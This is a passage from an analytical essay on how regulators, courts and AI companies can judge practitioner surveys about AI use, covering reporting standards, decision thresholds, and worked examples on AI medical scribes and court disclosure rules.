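Under AAPOR's code, researchers who survey volunteers should publish a margin of error only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it, and should otherwise state that they are giving no measure of precision. The code also reserves the words "survey" and "poll" for data that come mainly from people, so a company that has a chatbot imitate a thousand doctors shouldn't call the result a survey of doctors.

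By this standard, the AMA's report should also have stated whether the AMA drew a probability sample, whether it paid respondents and whether it weighted the answers, which would take at most a sentence each.

Eysenbach's CHERRIES checklist for web surveys asks researchers to describe the website and the wording of the invitation, because both affect who takes part. Besides the participation and completion rates that Blease's group reported, it asks for the view rate, the share of the site's visitors who open the survey. The view rate is far more useful than the other two for judging possible volunteer bias, and for the GP survey of January 2026 it was about 12 percent.

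A survey can meet a reporting standard and still be weak. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues followed the CHERRIES checklist. They report that they wrote to the coordinators of 4,405 residency programmes, that 645 confirmed passing the survey on, and that nobody recorded how many physicians received it. The fieldwork ended in November 2023, and the paper came out in 2025. Thanks to the checklist, readers can see these faults and allow for them.

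Official guidance is much less specific. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 presidential memorandum that committed US federal agencies to decisions guided by the best available science and data. The next administration withdrew it and ordered agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Neither policy specifies how much a survey should count, although a survey with no published sampling method would be hard to call reproducible. Agencies must also consider public comments on a proposed rule, but they don't have to act on them. The paper cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

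Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI consultations. Of the 779 commenters in their analysis of self-citation, 56 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once. This was common among universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, so it isn't a sign of bad faith. Often nobody else has surveyed an association's members. But officials regularly receive evidence produced by the people who want to persuade them. A regulator could reasonably ask anyone who submits a survey to attach the full questionnaire, the sampling method and the answers to every question, including those that don't support their argument.

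### A procedure for weighing a survey

With those documents in hand, an official could work through five steps.

1. **Name the claim.** Write down the sentence that the decision depends on, and check whether it is about what practitioners think, what they do or what AI changes. If the survey asked about something else, as with the AMA's ranking and patient safety, more respondents won't help.
2. **Check the frame, the wording and the date.** Find out who could have answered, what counted as "use" and when the fieldwork ended.
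3. **Discount for each fault.** Turn the published figure into a range. Suppose a volunteer survey from six months ago put AI use at 60 percent. If keen users raised the figure by 5 to 15 points, the true share at the time was 45 to 55 percent. If use has since grown by 1 or 2 points a month, it is now between 51 and 67 percent.
4. **Look for a log or an outcome check.** Even a rough one can narrow the range or show that the claim is wrong.
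5. **Match the proof to the stakes.** Ask what a mistake would cost in each direction and whether the decision can be undone.

The discounts in the third step are judgements, and two careful readers will choose different ones. The difference matters only if it would change the decision. Replacing the discounts with a score out of ten would be a mistake, because a survey can have a perfect sample and recent fieldwork and still ask the wrong question.

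The last step has a simple mathematical form. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true, $A$ the cost of acting if it is false, and $B$ the cost of not acting if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)A$ is less than $pB$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If acting needlessly would do a ninth as much damage as missing a real harm, a regulator should act once the claim of harm is 10 percent likely to be true. If the two mistakes would do equal damage, it should wait until the claim is 50 percent likely. A rule that expires after a year does less damage than a permanent one if it proves needless, so it requires less proof. Preventing irreversible harm also requires less proof, because failing to prevent it does more damage.

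The table gives a starting point for the fourth step.

| Claim | Practitioner survey | Usage or audit log | Trial or outcome record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners support a rule | Best source | No help | No help |
| Practitioners will adopt a tool or follow a rule | Weak for numbers, better for comparing options | Shows what they did afterwards | A pilot is better |
| A given share of the profession uses AI | Best source if the sample is good | Gives a minimum, for the products it covers | No help |
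| Practitioners use AI mainly for certain tasks | Misses small tasks | Good for one product | No help |
| AI saves time | Suggests a direction, not an amount | Good with a comparison group | Best source |
| Work is less exhausting with AI | Good | No help | Best source, with questionnaires inside a trial |
| A kind of error happens | Good for finding cases | Sometimes contains the error | Can confirm it |
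| AI harms people at a given rate | Poor | Poor by itself | Best source if large enough |

### Case one: a health regulator and AI scribes

Suppose a health regulator worries that AI scribes cause more serious harm than notes doctors write themselves, and is considering two rules. One would make suppliers report serious incidents and keep the original drafts. The other would ban any scribe without formal approval. The numbers in this example are invented, but the regulator would have to make similar guesses.

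A reporting rule is a small burden compared with missing a real danger, so the regulator will adopt one if it sees at least a 10 percent chance that scribes are more harmful. Formal approval could keep useful tools out of clinics for a year or more, so the regulator sets that threshold at 50 percent. From what it already knows, it puts the chance at 20 percent, which is enough to justify the reporting rule but not the approval rule.

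Then a medical association publishes a survey in which most doctors say they have seen significant errors in scribes' drafts. The chance of that result is 90 percent if scribes are more harmful, and perhaps 60 percent if they aren't, because doctors catch many errors before signing and make plenty of their own. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that scribes are more harmful from 20 to 27 percent, which isn't enough to change either decision.

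The regulator would learn more by auditing notes. Reviewers could compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, including some visits where the doctor wrote the note without a scribe. Suppose the audit has an 80 percent chance of finding more serious errors with scribes if scribes are more harmful, and a 10 percent chance if they aren't. A bad result would raise the probability that scribes are more harmful from 27 to 75 percent and justify requiring formal approval. A good result would lower it to about 8 percent, and the regulator could consider dropping even the reporting rule.

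The survey is still useful for designing the rules. The AMA's ranking suggests that many doctors fear blame for AI's mistakes, which may stop them from reporting those mistakes. A reporting scheme might therefore work better if it kept doctors' names confidential. To find out whether doctors read drafts before signing them, the regulator would do better to check an audit log of how long each draft was open than to ask doctors, since few would admit that they don't.

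If doctors had to fill in a one-minute form about AI for every note, a doctor with 20 notes a day would lose 20 minutes, while the better of the two scribes in the UCLA trial saved just under eight minutes. The regulator should therefore get its data from the software wherever possible.

### Case two: a court and the disclosure of AI use

A court that wants to catch invented cases might consider requiring lawyers to declare any use of AI in their filings. A survey can measure lawyers' support for the requirement, but it can't settle whether disclosure would reduce the number of invented cases, because that is a question about effects rather than opinion. Surveys can also help the court estimate how many filings involve AI, which affects how useful the declarations would be.

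Suppose that filings prepared with AI are ten times as likely as others to contain an invented case. If a share $s$ of filings involves AI, learning that a particular filing is one of them multiplies a judge's suspicion by

$$\frac{10}{10s + (1 - s)}$$

When 20 percent of filings involve AI, a filing with a declaration is 3.6 times as likely as the average filing to contain an invented case. At 80 percent, it is only 1.2 times as likely, and a judge would see the declaration on most filings and learn little from it.

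The four legal surveys published in 2026 reported rates of AI use between 41 and 89 percent. The factor is 2.1 at the lowest rate and 1.1 at the highest. None of the surveys measured the share of court filings that involved AI, which could be lower than any of these rates because a lawyer who uses AI for e-mails may never use it for court work. But use has been growing quickly, so a declaration that is fairly informative this year could be close to worthless in two years.

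Declarations are also self-reports, and lawyers who didn't check their citations have the most reason to hide their use of AI, because they may face sanctions. Others won't know that their research database contains AI, so the court would need to define "AI" carefully.

It would be simpler to make lawyers certify that they have checked every citation, however they found it. The court could then measure the problem by having staff look up the citations in a random sample of filings. If a sample of 1,000 filings contained no invented cases, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 1,000. If the court still wanted to try a disclosure rule, it could introduce it in some courtrooms six months before others and compare the results. A court can withdraw a procedural rule fairly easily, so it doesn't need overwhelming proof to run such a test.

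### When the reader is an AI company

AI companies usually need less proof than regulators to act on practitioners' feedback. If five lawyers complain that a tool deletes footnotes, engineers can try to reproduce the fault without first finding out what share of the profession has noticed it. Companies also have usage logs, so surveys are most useful for learning what the logs don't contain, such as why somebody gave up on a product or never tried it.

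The AMA's survey has some useful findings of this kind. Only 14 percent of physicians said they would like to receive AI training from AI companies, the least popular of nine options. Seventy-one percent were concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 percent for the institution's own tools. A supplier could reasonably conclude that it should offer training through hospitals and let them control the data.

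A company needs stronger evidence when it uses feedback to persuade other people than when it only wants to improve its own product. Anthropic says its interviews with 1,250 professionals can help improve Claude's character and training and inform the policies it supports. In the general sample, 86 percent said AI saves them time. This result favours Anthropic, which sells AI, chose the questions, conducted the interviews with its own model and used AI to help analyse them. Anthropic acknowledges that paid online workers may be more positive about AI than other people, and that participants may answer an AI interviewer differently from a human one. Unlike most professional bodies, it also released the transcripts, with participants' consent, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

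Money also flows between companies and the bodies that speak for practitioners. Education International's *United States* (2025) describes a training academy that the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, founded in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone reading the union's views on AI should know about that partnership, but it doesn't seem to have secured the union's agreement. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, reports that less than a year later the union's president, Randi Weingarten, gave a speech calling for wide restrictions on pupils' use of technology in class. A company that had taken the partnership as proof of teachers' support would have been badly surprised. Neither the partnership nor the speech measures what the union's members think.

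Companies could make practitioner surveys much easier to check by sharing totals that identify nobody:

- the number of active users in each profession every month, where customers have supplied job titles
- how often clinicians correct a scribe's draft before signing, with separate counts for drugs, doses and allergies
- how often a legal tool produces a citation that doesn't match a real case
- every question in their own surveys, with all the results.

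These figures would need careful reading, because a low rate of corrections could mean that the drafts are accurate or that nobody reads them. Still, publishing them would be more than most companies do now. Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Many of those businesses don't develop AI, and a company can supply data without citing anything. But AI developers have the usage logs, and regulators should be able to learn what the logs contain without waiting for a company to publish a blog post.

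### What regulators can find out now

Regulators have gained some access to incident reports but very little to usage data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States in February 2025. Only the EU had enacted requirements for developers both to report serious incidents and to monitor their systems after release. Brazil had proposed incident reporting. Since then, California has passed a law requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

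These laws mostly concern severe failures of the most powerful models. A patient's death might qualify in the EU, but an invented case in a court filing probably wouldn't. Medical device makers must separately report serious incidents, but whether a scribe counts as a device depends on the country and on what the software does with the recording.

A medical or legal regulator cannot learn from any of this how many practitioners use AI, and may do better to ask the organisations it already oversees. A hospital knows how many of its doctors opened its AI scribe last month, and a law firm knows how many AI licences it pays for. Data from even 50 randomly chosen hospitals would be a useful check on a national survey, although it would miss doctors who use a chatbot on their own phones.

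### The cost of waiting

Demanding better evidence can do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report that calls this the "evidence dilemma," in which early action on thin evidence may prove unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared. Suppose that AI scribes seriously harm one patient in every 50,000 visits and that doctors in a large country use them in 2 million visits a month. If a regulator waited six months for an audit, scribes would seriously harm 240 patients in that time. Pausing all scribes would have drawbacks too, because doctors would lose the relief that trials have found, and exhausted doctors make mistakes.

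Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to keep records and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require reporting sooner, since reporting produces the missing evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticise them for vague proposals and undisclosed industry ties, and the two groups disagree about how urgent regulation is. Their principles are still compatible, because a reporting rule commits a regulator to much less than a ban does.

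Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of such rules practically negligible. They have large AI developers in mind, for whom filling in a registration form takes almost no effort. Such paperwork is a greater burden for a small medical practice or a solicitor working alone, as the one-minute form for scribes shows.

A regulator that can't wait for better data could introduce a modest rule for a year and collect the data in that time. It should announce in advance which results would lead it to tighten or drop the rule. Otherwise people will have grown used to the rule by the time the data arrive, and both its supporters and its critics will find figures that confirm what they already thought.
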